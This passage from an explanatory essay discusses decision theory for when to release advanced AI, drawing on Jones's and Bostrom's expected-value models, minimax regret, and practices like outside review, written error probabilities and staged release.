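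### Expected-value studies of AI timing

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much risk from AI is worth accepting. They consider humanity as a whole rather than one company, so their calculations leave out rivals and market share.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds a tenth of a year's consumption and brings an expected loss of a hundredth of a life, so continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption.

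As people get richer, each additional dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison. How soon they should stop using the AI depends on how quickly this happens. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility), people should use it for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, having accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

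On Jones's figures, infinite consumption would make the second group's lives only a sixth better than life today, so they should not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. They feel no regret in the model, so their caution comes only from the value they put on outcomes.

In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) estimated that even very risk-averse people would accept about a 25% risk of being killed by an AI that halved death rates. These people value longer life much more than additional wealth. They consider dying of cancer and being killed by AI equally bad, so only their total risk of death matters to them.

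Bostrom builds his whole calculation on this point. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would extend that to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

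(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%. If it extended life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33.3%.

These limits apply if the only alternative is never to launch. Waiting is often better, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated with future years of life counting as much as present ones.

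| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 10% of its level each year | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The figure of 8.1 months comes from weighing the safety gained by waiting against the deaths that occur in the meantime. A year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, since people have 40 years left on average. Each of them had an 80% chance of benefiting from a launch, so a year's delay also loses about two percentage points. Because the gain and the loss are nearly equal from the start, a long wait isn't worthwhile.

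That assumption probably overstates the losses from a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population each year, not 2.5%. Waiting a year would then lose about 0.6 percentage points and still gain two, so the best delay in this example should be longer than eight months.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under many of the settings he considers, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, holding a finished model is usually more useful than pausing training. But a system can also do damage inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Bostrom adds that pausing too early can backfire, because people who conclude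 that the pause was pointless may refuse to stop later when it matters.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's calculation does leave out a great deal, including everyone who has not yet been born. In a comment on the paper, apparently his own, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. His 2003 work showed that someone who counts future generations fully could favour even a very long delay if it made extinction less likely.

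People alive today would not agree on a date either. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. AI company founders are rich, but they may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that they "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". Any single figure for the public's threshold, like the 9.1% in the example, averages over people who would choose differently.

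A society can spend money to reduce the risk as well as choose when to take it. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

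### Problems with expected value

Jones describes his two values for the yearly risk of extinction, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up". In his model with log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and stop immediately if it is 2%. No test available today could distinguish between these two risks. Some of Bostrom's results are just as sensitive to his assumptions. If the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it, it is best in his model to launch at once, but if people discount future years by 3% a year, it is best never to launch.

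Mathematics doesn't settle whether to use probabilities. Anderson and Zachary explain that in 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable rules acts as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. Minimax regret must therefore break one of his rules. But Jörg Stoye later found eight other rules that only minimax regret satisfies. Savage's proof also shows only that a consistent person acts as if she had probabilities, not that those probabilities are accurate.

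Anderson and Zachary also describe a compromise for a decision-maker who can narrow down the probabilities but not fix them. She considers every probability she finds credible and chooses the option whose worst expected regret is smallest. Suppose an executive in the 10-and-100 example is confident only that the risk is between 1% and 8%. Her expected regret is at most 0.08 × 100 = 8 if she releases and at most 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 if she waits, so she releases. If the risk could be as high as 20%, the maximum for releasing rises to 20, and she waits. Under this rule, unlike plain minimax regret, a one-in-a-million accident does not determine the choice.

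Tiny chances of vast outcomes are a problem for expected value too. Suppose a good future would contain a million times as many people as are alive now. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth as much as saving everyone alive today, and would justify almost any delay. Someone else could imagine an equally vast benefit that people would lose by waiting, and use it to justify releasing a model almost regardless of the risk. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the decision would depend on who imagined the larger outcome.

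Regret aversion makes this problem worse, since a convex Q gives vast gaps more than proportional weight. Capping how good an outcome can be, as Jones's more cautious formulas do, reduces the problem. But the cap is a value judgment, and people who care about future generations may reasonably reject it.

### Practices that could bring choices closer to expected value

#### Written probabilities for both errors

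A company can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Manski criticises medical trials for treating the corresponding errors unequally. Doctors usually keep the existing treatment unless a trial gives strong evidence against it, however much patients would gain from a better one. He recommends multiplying the probability of each error by the loss it causes.

Suppose a company can set the pass mark on a safety test at one of three levels. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 10.

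| Pass mark | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail | Expected loss if 5% of models are dangerous | Expected loss if 30% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| High | 4% | 50% | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The best mark depends on how common dangerous models are and on both errors, which are passing dangerous models and causing delays. A manager who considered only one error would always choose the high mark to stop dangerous models, or always choose the low mark to avoid delays.

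The evidence that writing down estimates improves release decisions is indirect. Hill and Stein could show that biologists overestimated the danger of being scooped only because the biologists had given numbers to compare with the record. An AI company could check its forecasts about rivals in the same way, within months. Forecasts of accidents take much longer to check. If each of 20 releases has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 36% chance that none of them does, and a company that had estimated 1% would seem to have been right.

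#### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers don't share the company's stake in being first, and they can find problems that its staff missed, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Such findings are good evidence that reviewers can improve a model, but weaker evidence that they improve the decision about when to release it. If people blame reviewers for accidents and never for delays, the reviewers will have their own reasons to fear releasing too early more than waiting too long, so they also need to estimate the harm that waiting would do.

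Safety tests may also reveal less than a company hopes. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. Suppose reviewers think a system's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. If it passes three tests, they can be 87% sure that the risk is 5%. But if the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, three passes make them only 59% sure that the risk is 10%. Tests like these can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't settle a decision that depends on whether the risk is above or below 9.1%.

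#### Staged release

Releasing a model to a few users first can resolve some disagreements about risk. Suppose the risk in the 10-and-100 example is 8%. An executive who goes by expected value releases the model, and a regret-averse one waits. Now the company adds the option of a limited release to vetted users, which gains 3 if the model is safe and loses only 5 if it isn't. The limited release has an expected value of 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the full one, so the first executive switches to it, and the regret-averse executive also prefers it to a full release or waiting.

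A company that bears only a quarter of the harm would still choose the full release, worth 7.2 to it, over the limited one, worth 2.7. Staging therefore helps much more with differing attitudes to risk than with harm that falls on other people.

Manski gives a reason to divide a decision even without probabilities. A planner who gives everyone the same treatment risks one large error, while one who splits the population makes both errors on a smaller scale. If withholding a safe model loses 10 and releasing a harmful one loses 100, minimax regret would give the model to one user in eleven. This calculation assumes that each person's treatment affects only that person. That is often false of AI, because one criminal with access to a model can attack thousands of people who don't have it. Who gets early access therefore matters more than how many people do. The first outside users of Mythos,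 for example, were organisations that could repair software.

A stage is useful only if what the company learns from it can change the next one. Bostrom recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each test result, instead of fixing a launch date. A company that did this would launch sooner if its model kept passing and later if it kept failing.
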